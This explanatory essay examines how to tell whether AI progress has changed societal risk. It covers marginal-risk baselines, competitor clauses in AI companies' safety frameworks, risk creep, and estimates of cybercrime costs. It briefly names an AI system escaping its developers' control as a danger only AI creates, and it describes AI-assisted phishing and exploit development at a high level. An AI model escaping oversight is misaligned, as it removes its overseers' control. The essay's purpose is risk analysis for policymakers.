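# How to Tell Whether AI Progress Has Changed the Risks Society Faces

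## What it means for AI to change society's safety

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can both add to the dangers a society faces and remove some of them. A program that finds weak points in a hospital's software helps both the criminal who wants to break in and the engineer who wants to keep the criminal out. Governments, AI companies and insurers have to judge which effect is larger each time a more capable system appears. They borrow many of their methods from older fields such as nuclear and aerospace safety, but these methods fit AI poorly. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), but nobody can write such a list for an AI system that people use for almost anything.

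Software security is one example. Companies and researchers publish the vulnerabilities they find, which are flaws that an attacker could use to break into a computer. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that the monthly count rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) attributes the increase to better AI tools. Is society less safe as a result?

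The number of flaws found does not by itself show whether society has become more or less safe. Each flaw existed before anyone found it. If the manufacturer finds it first and customers install the repair, attackers have one fewer way in. If an attacker finds it first, or reads the public notice and strikes before customers have installed the repair, the danger grows. Part of the increase may also come from automated numbering of flaws, which can inflate the total without a matching rise in threats, as IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* notes. To judge whether the risk has changed, an analyst needs a few exact terms and an explanation of how a capability leads to damage.

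### Risk, harm and the terms of comparison

Official definitions of risk are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The European Union's AI Act and ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, use nearly the same words. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the Guide 51 definition to AI. Under these definitions, a 1% chance of a cyberattack in the next year that closes a city's hospitals for a week is a risk, whether or not the attack happens.

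The definition doesn't specify which event to count, and the probability depends on that choice. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) discusses this problem at length. If each of 1,000 hospitals independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious attack in a given year, the chance that at least one of them is attacked is about 63%. The manager of a single hospital can therefore reasonably worry about other things, but the health minister has to take the risk of an attack seriously.

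Analysts must also choose how to combine probability with severity. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. By that measure, a one-in-ten chance of losing £1 million equals a one-in-a-million chance of losing £100 billion, because the expected loss is £100,000 in both cases. Few governments would treat the two alike, and Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as putting severity first. The average works well for frequent losses such as card fraud. For catastrophes, it hides the severity that people care about, so it is better to state likelihood and severity separately.

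*CENTRY* adds that the risk a model poses depends on the conditions in which it is used. A voice-cloning system poses less risk to a bank whose staff call customers back on a known number than to one whose staff act on the first call.

Realised harm is harm that has already happened, such as the money fraud victims lost last year. Money that people may lose to fraud next year is a risk.

A baseline is the level of harm or risk against which an analyst measures a change. Someone who sets this year's ransom payments to computer criminals beside those of 2021 has made 2021 the baseline. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI system in question: here, the ransoms that the same criminals would have collected this year with no AI to help them. People mix the two up constantly. An analyst can look up a past baseline in the records, but nobody ever observes the counterfactual,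 and if ransom payments were already climbing before criminals took up AI, the 2021 figure makes AI look guilty of growth it had no part in. (Much of the policy debate concerns "marginal risk", the difference between the risk with an AI system and the risk at a chosen baseline, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal.)

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with AI than with the other tools they could use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it by dividing people's performance with AI by their performance with conventional tools such as a search engine. If 4 in 100 novices finish a task with a search engine and 20 in 100 finish it with an AI assistant, the ratio is 5. Rates of 1 in 1,000 and 5 in 1,000 would give the same ratio, so it means little without the underlying rates. If some people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds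 with conventional tools, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that AI has made something newly possible. In a small trial, that result can occur by chance. If the true success rate with conventional tools is 5%, a group of 20 people will have no successes about 36% of the time.

### From a capability to damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to harm into five steps: developers create a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harmful event occurs, and wider damage follows. The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends an email tailored to one person to steal access to a company's systems. The table follows this example through the five steps, and its last column lists the evidence an analyst might find at each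 step.

| Link in the chain | In the phishing case | What can break it | What an analyst can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | A model can write convincing personal emails | The developer trains the model to refuse | Scores on capability tests |
| People gain access | Criminals can use the model | Gradual release; closing abusers' accounts | Numbers of users and downloads |
| Someone misuses it, or it fails by itself | Criminals send the emails | Hiding staff contact details; credible threats of punishment | Reports of attempts |
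| Some attempts succeed | An employee gives away access | Staff training; warning tools; tight limits on who can open sensitive files | Confirmed break-ins |
| Damage follows | The thieves sell weapon designs to a foreign state | Decoy documents among the real ones | Financial losses, injuries, deaths |

Defences at the last three links, which Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation, work even if the AI system doesn't change. Because of these defences, the same capability can be more dangerous in the month of its release than three years later, or in one country than in its neighbour.

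In a case from May 2026, Google's security analysts found attackers with a zero-day exploit, a method of attacking a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The analysts believed AI had helped to develop it, the first time they had identified such a case. The group planned to use the exploit on a wide scale, and Google's discovery may have prevented that, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The criminals had also made errors that probably got in their way, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and Google told the maker about the flaw. The attackers had the capability, access and intention to carry out a mass attack, but it apparently never happened.

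The chain can also run without an attacker. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, sorted cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, into six mechanisms. Three were unintentional: errors by the AI system, failures of the people supervising it, and harm that came from putting it to work in a particular setting. For accidents, the number of uses takes the place of the number of attempts. If a driverless car causes one injury in every million miles, a fleet that grows from one million miles a year to a hundred million will cause a hundred times as many injuries, though no car has become worse. (Whether the roads have become more dangerous depends on who would have driven those miles instead.)

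Evidence for one step between AI capability and harm to society does not establish the next step. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", and they regard benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models, as useful mainly for showing that a capability exists. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a model that outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. The report describes as uncertain how much this raises the danger of biological weapons, because an attacker would still need equipment, controlled materials and practical competence. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), an earlier account of these steps, explains more generally that people who misuse AI often also need abilities unrelated to AI.

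AI companies base their safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangers they test for and how they respond, largely on capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that these thresholds are used as a proxy for risk and often leave out the threat landscape. The objection is sound, but companies understandably rely on capability because it is the only part of the risk they can observe directly before release. Hoffmann's findings are consistent with the objection. In the incidents so far, harm has correlated only weakly with models' general capability, and many cases involved simple, single-purpose systems.

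An absence of attacks also does not prove that AI lacks the capability, since criminals may not have started using it yet.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) expresses the later links as a formula. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm at the baseline, summed over every route by which harm could occur.

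In a hypothetical case, fraudsters make 100,000 attempts a year, one in 100 succeeds, and each success costs the victim £500, for an expected annual loss of £500,000. AI then lets them make 300,000 attempts a year. If nothing else changes, the loss triples to £1.5 million. But if banks install better filters in the same year and only one attempt in 400 succeeds, the loss is £375,000, less than before AI arrived. An investigator who counted only attempts would conclude that fraud had become a bigger problem, even though losses had fallen.

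### Three claims that people confuse

Someone who blames AI for a harm may be claiming that AI was involved in it, that AI caused additional harm, or that the total risk to society rose. Evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for the others.

Involvement is the easiest to establish. In Hoffmann's analysis, a case counts as AI harm only if the AI system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. Suppose a gang has sent the same number of fraudulent emails every year, and this year its members have a chatbot write them instead of writing them by hand. The same share of recipients pays, and they pay the same sums. AI was involved, because the victims lost money through text that an AI system wrote. But it caused no additional harm, because the gang would have taken the same money without it. If nothing else in the country has changed, total risk has not risen either.

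The harm AI added is the difference between actual losses and what losses would have been without AI. Losses here fell from £500,000 to £375,000. If the banks would have installed the filters anyway, then without AI the fraudsters would have made 100,000 attempts against the new defences and taken only £125,000, so AI added £250,000 of harm even though total harm fell. If the filters themselves run on AI and would not otherwise exist, losses without AI would have been £500,000, and AI as a whole saved the victims £125,000. The records of losses are identical in both cases, so the answer depends on what the banks would have done without AI, which nobody can observe.

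AI can also add harm without leaving a trace. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual trackers of software vulnerabilities do not record AI's contribution, even where other sources confirm it. A count of known AI cases may therefore overstate the additional harm, because it includes the chatbot-writing gang, but it may also understate it, because it misses attackers who did not disclose their tools. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

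The claim about total risk is the broadest because it covers every cause of harm and every protection. Governments and insurers usually care about this claim most.

### Why risk and harm can move apart

Risk can rise for years while realised harm stays flat, most obviously when the harm is rare. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster rises tenfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The chance of five years in a row without the disaster falls only from about 99.5% to about 95%, so five such years are almost no evidence that the risk did not rise. A count of damage also leaves out near misses, like the one in May 2026. Defences can keep losses level for a time while attempts multiply, until a single failure lets through the harm they had been holding back.

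Harm can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Bernardi and colleagues recall that pedestrian collisions in the United Kingdom rose and later fell, and that speed limits and road-safety campaigns helped to reduce deaths. Trends in cybercrime are harder to interpret because AI could plausibly contribute to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that trends in reported attacks may reflect AI assistance or unrelated factors. Google's researchers, quoted in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), give two examples of unrelated factors that can easily change the monthly number of exploited flaws. These are the timing of software makers' announcements and a burst of activity by one group of attackers.

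Analysts therefore watch both leading indicators, such as scores on capability tests, which should move before harm occurs, and lagging indicators, such as insurance losses, which move only afterward. The table above runs roughly from leading to lagging, so the measures lower down are closer to real damage but arrive later. Jackson and colleagues describe one attempt to link test scores to harm, in which experts estimate how much a rise in a score (a "key risk indicator") should change a quantity in a risk model, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds.

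The delay can mislead careful people. In July 2026, Business Standard found no rise in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, and a security expert it quoted dismissed the "doom and gloom prophets". At the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. The two used different data, so their findings may differ because of method as well as timing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

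An analyst therefore first chooses what to compare with, because every later number depends on it, and then measures the harm that already occurs. The next steps are to test whether a new capability really helps people do harm and to convert the results into estimates of risk, using separate methods for catastrophes too rare to count. Real-world data is worth searching for a change only after these steps. If the analyst finds one, they separate AI's part in it from that of other causes. Finally, the analyst can weigh new dangers against new protections and decide whether the evidence is strong enough for the action that someone wants to take.

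## Choosing what to compare with

Suppose a company releases a new AI model, and the chance of a cyberattack closing a city's hospitals for a week is now 3.26% a year. The chance would be 3.10% without that model, 2.00% if attackers had only the AI of 2023, and 1.90% if they had no modern AI. The company reports that its model raised the risk by 5%, while the hospitals complain that AI has raised it by 72%. Both are correct about marginal risk, and their figures differ only because the company's baseline is a world without its new model and the hospitals' baseline is a world without modern AI.

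Analysts often work with marginal risk because absolute risk, the total amount, is hard to estimate. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Comparing two risks can still be informative when nobody knows either probability precisely.

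*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes marginal risk as usually the better measure when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. Marginal and total risk are the same for a danger that only AI can create, such as a system escaping its developers' control, because the risk without AI is zero. The paper also recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The hospitals should therefore report the increase of 1.36 percentage points alongside the 72%.

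### Four baselines

Most of the debate concerns four baselines, and each suits a different decision.

| Baseline | Question it helps to answer | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without modern AI | How much has AI as a whole changed the danger? | A government is deciding how much to spend on protection | Nobody can observe such a world |
| A fixed past date, such as 2023 | How far has the danger moved since then? | An analyst is tracking the total over many releases | Changes unrelated to AI can slip into the result |
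| The best models already available | Does this one release make matters worse? | A company is deciding whether to release or withhold a model | Small increases pile up unnoticed |
| A competitor's model | Do stricter safeguards than the competitor's still prevent harm? | A company is deciding whether one particular safeguard is worth its cost | The least careful company sets the standard |

The fixed date needs some care, because there are two ways to use it. An analyst can compare 2026 as it is with 2023 as it was. As with the ransom payments, AI then gets the blame for unrelated changes, such as a new criminal gang or a war. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) raises this objection to fixed baselines. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

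The alternative is to compare 2026 as it is with 2026 as it would have been if AI had stopped improving in 2023. The gang and the war are present in both versions, so their effects cancel out. But the analyst has to estimate what the second version would have been like. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, uses this comparison in one of its thresholds. The threshold covers models that could stand in for the scarce specialists whom a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit, and a footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

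Companies also compare a new model with their own previous one, which is convenient because they already have both but can be misleading. If a competitor already sells a better model, the improvement over the company's old model overstates what attackers gain from the release. If the old model was dangerous, a small improvement over it is little evidence that the new one is safe.

### How small increases add up

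*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper for a 2025 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reduces the choice to two types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, so it covers the first two rows of the table. A post-AI baseline includes "the most risk-enabling models already available". The paper reviews AI developers' safety frameworks and finds that they do not consistently specify which type they use.

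The Frontier Model Forum's survey of its members shows that this inconsistency matters in practice. In mid-2025, Anthropic compared a model's capabilities before safeguards were added with a fixed 2023 baseline. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, meaning ones that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. If a new model gave attackers exactly as much help as a competitor's model released the month before, it could count as a serious increase in risk by Anthropic's method but would add nothing by Meta's. So if both companies reported "no significant marginal risk", they would not necessarily mean the same thing.

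The main concern in the ICML paper is that with post-AI baselines, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose ten models are released one after another, and each raises the existing risk by 5%. Every developer compares its model with what was already available and reports a 5% increase. But the increases compound, so after the tenth release the risk is 1.05 to the tenth power, or about 1.63, times its original level. The hospitals' risk rose from 2.00% to 3.26% in this way. Five more such releases would bring it to more than double its original level.

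A company that investigates only increases above 10% would never have opened an investigation, and it might not even have noticed such small increases. If 40% of people complete a test task with the old model and 42% with the new one, that 5% rise is too small to distinguish from chance in a trial with 200 people in each group.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this accumulation "risk creep". Limiting the increase per release does little to stop it, since a company can stay under the limit by releasing smaller improvements more often. Limiting each company separately doesn't help much either. If ten companies each add 1% in the same month, the risk rises by more than 10%.

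The arithmetic assumes that nothing lowers the risk between releases. If hospitals improved their defences enough to cut the risk by 5% after each release, ten releases would leave it slightly lower than at the start. The developers would still report ten increases of 5%, because each measured only the effect of its own model. Nobody could tell from those ten reports alone whether a city's risk had risen by 63% or barely changed.

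### Clauses about competitors

Some companies go further and use a competitor's model to decide how strong their own safeguards should be. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each wording.

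| Company | Date of wording | Key words | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards on this condition if a competitor's dangerous model lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security" | Google may lower its recommended security for a model without such capabilities |
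| Meta | February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | A model is "critical" only if this is true of a catastrophic scenario |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | "over and above currently available tools and information" | Microsoft counts only the extra help, and the available tools include models anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Amazon counts only the extra help, and other companies' models may be among the tools |
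| Anthropic | July 2026 | "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems" | Anthropic may use this argument to go ahead, with extra disclosure and approval |

The first two clauses directly affect a company's protections. The wording from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon applies earlier, when the company decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need special protection. Williams and colleagues understandably found it unclear how Meta applies its test. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, either model could enable the same catastrophe. Read literally, a test of whether the catastrophe "would not occur" without a given model would clear both, because the other model could still enable it.

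OpenAI attached the most explicit conditions. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed and then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). It may be changed or dropped, because in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

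Anthropic has moved furthest from its original position. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in its first framework, in 2023, to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The only exception concerning competitors was for an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

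In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high but goes ahead, partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to press for regulation. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to say when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited.

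### The argument over competitor baselines

The case for these clauses is clearest when anyone can download a model that does everything a company's own model can. Spending heavily to prevent theft of the company's model then protects almost nobody, because thieves can download the other one. Google's clause covers roughly this situation. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding on security, but its position on other safety measures is less clear.

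Anthropic argues more broadly that if one careful developer stops to add protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. On this view, the test is whether the company's presence reduces the risk for everyone, and promising to act as if it were the only developer could make the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, but it wants to be ready.

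The argument depends on facts that companies can rarely check. A company relying on a competitor's weak safeguards has to know that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would leave total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of these. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the relevant danger threshold. A competitor's model is even harder to judge, because many protections can't be seen in its answers and companies keep some of them secret. Commercial pressure also pushes companies towards deciding that they can relax their safeguards.

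The claim about total risk fails most clearly for accidents. Suppose one chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and gives dangerous health advice in one of every million. A second chatbot has 100 million conversations a day but stricter safeguards, and gives such advice in one of every 10 million. Together they give dangerous advice in 20 conversations a day. If the second chatbot's developer relaxes its safeguards to match the first's, the total rises to 110, although neither chatbot is worse than one already on the market.

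Deliberate misuse is less clear-cut. When a second company relaxes its safeguards, a terrorist gains little if he already uses the least protected model. But if he doesn't know which model that is, or finds it difficult to run, a famous product with weak safeguards would help him where an obscure one did not. Williams and colleagues add that two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone. They consider it unlikely that the second model would add nothing, and questionable that attackers know about the least protected model or can switch to it easily.

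Marginal risk is also a flawed measure when several companies could each cause the same disaster. Suppose three companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing it. The total risk is about 3%, and the third company adds 0.98 percentage points. If each chance is 90% instead, the third company raises the total from 99% to 99.9%, adding 0.9 points. Its marginal risk is slightly smaller in the second case, even though disaster is almost certain.

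In that second world each company can say, correctly, that stopping alone would change very little, and no company answers for the total. A defender of the clauses could reply that this is a fact about the situation and not a mistake in the arithmetic. That seems right, but it also means that the useful question is what would happen if they all stopped together, and a comparison with competitors leaves that possibility out. (If the danger comes from a technique that all three share, their risks are not independent, and the third company adds even less. On the other hand, a third competitor may make the other two hurry.)

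Courts have faced a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause the disease. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at their mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

If companies agree that they would all be safer holding back together, they mainly need assurance that the others will do so. Conditional promises can help provide it. Anthropic commits to match or exceed its competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying its own models if necessary, if it has strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk. It also promises to require a strong safety argument before going ahead if it has a significant lead. These promises tie Anthropic's caution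 to other companies' good behaviour, whereas OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's earlier one respond to their bad behaviour. Such promises work only to the extent that others trust them, and Anthropic lost some of that trust when it rewrote its policy. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that breaking them makes coordination between companies and governments harder.

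### The rail rule

Other industries routinely judge new systems against existing ones. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues quote a definition of it, which says that a new system "must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art". Like a post-AI baseline, this standard moves over time, because each new railway system becomes part of what the next one has to match.

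If each new signalling system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces, the baseline can only stay the same or become safer. Ten successive systems that each added 5% to the risk would raise it by 63%, but this rule would reject the first of them. If each were 5% safer than the last, the risk would fall by 40%. Under a competitor clause, the least protected rival can become the reference point, so the baseline worsens when a rival behaves badly. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

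However, AI companies could not simply adopt the rail rule. New signalling usually replaces the old equipment, but criminals still have the older AI models when a new one is released, so its risk adds to the existing risk. A model that is no more dangerous than its predecessor can still raise the total risk if many more people use it. The rule therefore fits AI best where a system takes over an existing job, as when a driverless car replaces a human driver.

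Even then, there may be no reliable record of how well the old process worked. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare an AI system with the process it replaces when nobody knows which outcomes were correct. The paper points out that people often regard long-standing processes as safe merely by convention. For example, a bank that replaces its fraud investigators with an AI system may never have measured how much fraud the investigators missed.

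### Reporting both baselines

An analyst reporting one model's effect can avoid most of these problems by comparing it with both a fixed and a moving baseline, in absolute terms. For the hospitals, the report would contain these figures.

| Comparison | Risk per year | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| With the new model | 3.26% | – |
| Moving baseline: all models available before this release | 3.10% | 0.16 points (5%) |
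| Fixed baseline: the same year, with only the AI of 2023 | 2.00% | 1.26 points (63%) |

The company needs the moving baseline to decide whether withholding this model would prevent much harm, while the health minister needs the fixed one to decide whether hospitals now require more protection, whoever is to blame. If the increase in risk stays small against the moving baseline but keeps growing against the fixed one, restricting one model at a time is probably not enough, and the response has to cover the whole industry or include stronger defences for hospitals.

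The report should also state which models the moving baseline includes, because the choice can hide much of an increase in risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a baseline "with current AI" may or may not include the company's own earlier models. A company that includes them can shrink its reported increase by releasing in stages. The report should also state whether the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release. If every company counted these, each could behave recklessly because it predicted that the others would.

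The fixed baseline becomes harder to estimate every year because fewer people remember how they worked with the tools of 2023. Testers can slow this by keeping some models from that year and running each new test on them as well as on the latest models. They should still publish a range for the comparison with the fixed baseline, which will usually be wider than the range for the moving baseline.

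Somebody must also decide in advance how large the fixed figure may become. The ICML paper recommends that developers prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, but few developers have said what level of risk would be unacceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on how well they define the risk they are willing to tolerate, and all scored below 25%.

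## Measuring the harm that already occurs

A limit on how much harm AI may add is hard to apply without an estimate of how much harm already occurs. Suppose a company promises to act once its models add $100 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. If cybercrime now costs $10 billion a year, that cost has to rise elevenfold before the company acts. If it costs $10 trillion, a rise of 1% is enough. Published estimates of the annual cost differ by about as much as these two figures.

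In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, written for GovAI, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried to narrow the range of estimates and arrived at about $500 billion a year. Their method is a useful model for measuring any common harm, partly because they make clear which parts are guesses.

### From a definition to a total

There is no agreed definition of cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues took theirs from the US National Academies. It covers two kinds of crime: attacks on computers and data, and older crimes, mainly fraud, that criminals commit with the help of technology. Thieves frequently steal personal data to commit fraud with it, so a baseline that counted only hacking, as discussions of AI often do, would miss much of the harm that hacking causes. The definition applies whatever the motive, so government spying and political hacking count too.

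The next choice is which costs to include. Lukosiute and colleagues add up direct losses (such as a ransom paid to a gang that locked a firm's files), response costs (such as the bills from consultants and lawyers afterwards) and defence (spending to prevent attacks). They leave out indirect costs, such as lost orders, stolen designs and deaths after an attack on a hospital, because estimates of them depend so heavily on judgement. They admit that the harms they couldn't quantify may be larger than the ones they counted. The $500 billion is therefore of little use to a health minister worried about closed hospitals.

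They then reviewed 27 estimates, only seven of which the original source had published. They calculated the other 20 themselves from other people's data. The calculation is simple in principle. For each type of crime, an analyst multiplies the number of possible victims by the share who become victims and by the average loss, then adds up the results. Most estimates get at least one of these numbers wrong.

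The RAND Corporation's 2018 models put the global cost of cyberattacks at $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two don't include the probability of an attack, so they show what the world would lose if attackers succeeded everywhere. The second also treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third starts from about 900 incidents that were serious enough to enter a commercial database and assumes that every company in an industry loses the same share of its revenue as those victims did, which comes to about 22% of the world's economic output. People often cite these figures as estimates of actual losses, but RAND never meant them that way.

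Complaints to the FBI have a different weakness, which is that they omit crimes victims never report. Americans and some foreigners reported losses of $16.6 billion in 2024. To estimate a world total, Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied this by 3.8, the ratio of the world economy to the American one, and then corrected for unreported crimes. The total is about $630 billion if victims report one crime in ten, but $70 billion if they report nine in ten.

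Surveys avoid most of this problem because they ask a random sample of people or firms whether they were victims, including those who never told the police. The UK government surveys businesses every year. Of the 2,180 firms in the 2025 survey, 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money or lost files. The worst incident at each firm with a bad outcome cost £8,260 on average. Converted to dollars and spread over all firms, victims or not, that comes to $726 each. The table shows how Lukosiute and colleagues turned $726 into a worldwide figure.

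| Step | Multiply by | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst incident, averaged over UK firms | – | $726 | Survey |
| Add the firms' other incidents | 3 | $2,178 | Judgement |
| Extend to all UK firms with employees | 1.43 million | $3.1 billion | Official statistics |
| Add public bodies, such as hospitals | 1.8 | $5.6 billion | Assumes that losses follow economic size |
| Extend to the world | 32 | $179 billion | Same assumption |

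Lukosiute and colleagues round the result to $200 billion. This estimate depends most on the multiplier of 3. Firms that noticed attacks had about 20 a year, and the survey asked for the cost of only the worst one. The multiplier should be 1 if the other 19 cost nothing, which would make the world total $60 billion, and 20 if they were all as bad as the worst, which would make it $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues chose 3 because a few bad incidents probably account for most of the damage. That is plausible, but they say they are highly uncertain about it.

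Lukosiute and colleagues estimated losses to individuals from a 2020 survey in which Breen, Herley and Redmiles asked about 10,000 American adults about six crimes, including card fraud and online purchases that never arrived. The average loss was $49 per adult, or $61 after inflation. These six crimes made up about 30% of cybercrimes against individuals in the FBI's complaints, so the loss from all cybercrimes against individuals would be about $204 per adult. Multiplying that by 267 million American adults, and then by 3.8 to scale from the United States to the world, gives $207 billion. The 30% share is uncertain, however. Lukosiute and colleagues also report that it had fallen to 14% by 2024, while cryptocurrency and investment fraud grew. At 14%, the total would be about $440 billion.

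Both calculations assume that losses rise in line with the size of a country's economy. That can't be quite right, since the security company Kaspersky finds less ransomware in Russia and its neighbours than elsewhere, probably because many ransomware gangs live there.

The last part of the estimate was spending on defence. Market research firms put global cybersecurity spending in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion, and Lukosiute and colleagues used a midpoint of $200 billion. Some of that money pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes, so they assumed that half of the $200 billion went to defence.

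| Part of the baseline | Per year |
|---|---|
| Individuals' direct losses | about $200 billion |
| Businesses' and institutions' direct losses and response costs | about $200 billion |
| Defence spending not counted above | about $100 billion |
| Total | about $500 billion |
| 90% confidence interval | $100 billion to $1 trillion |

A confidence interval is a range of values compatible with the data at a stated level of confidence. This one seems to rest more on the team's judgement than on statistical calculation, which is unavoidable when several of the multipliers are themselves judgements.

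Lukosiute and colleagues also ran a check from the criminals' side. At least 370,000 people worldwide are forced to work as scammers, many in compounds in South-East Asia. Multiplying their number by the monthly quotas that escapees describe gives $111 billion to $300 billion a year, while an estimate based on the ransoms that gangs demand for releasing them gives no more than $35 billion. The true figure is probably between $35 billion and $111 billion. Nobody knows what share of the world's scammers these workers make up, so the check rules out very little.

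The $500 billion total also draws on surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release. The American survey dates from 2020, but the British one describes a period when criminals already had chatbots. An analyst therefore can't use the total as a baseline for the cost of cybercrime without modern AI, or with only the AI of 2023.

### Why a 20% rise would be invisible

If the baseline of $500 billion a year is right, a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year, close to the "hundreds of billions" that OpenAI's safety framework gives as a measure of catastrophic harm. A rise of just 0.2% would add $1 billion, the threshold used by both the AI company xAI and California's law on advanced AI. These thresholds mostly concern single disasters, and companies haven't made clear whether millions of small crimes with the same total cost should count.

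Criminals could raise the cost of cybercrime by 20% without any new kind of attack, by doing what they already do somewhat faster. But a rise from $500 billion to $600 billion would be undetectable when the estimated cost ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This uncertainty also makes it unclear how much cybercrime would have to grow to reach the threshold of an additional $100 billion. It would have to double if it now costs $100 billion, but grow by only 10% if it costs $1 trillion.

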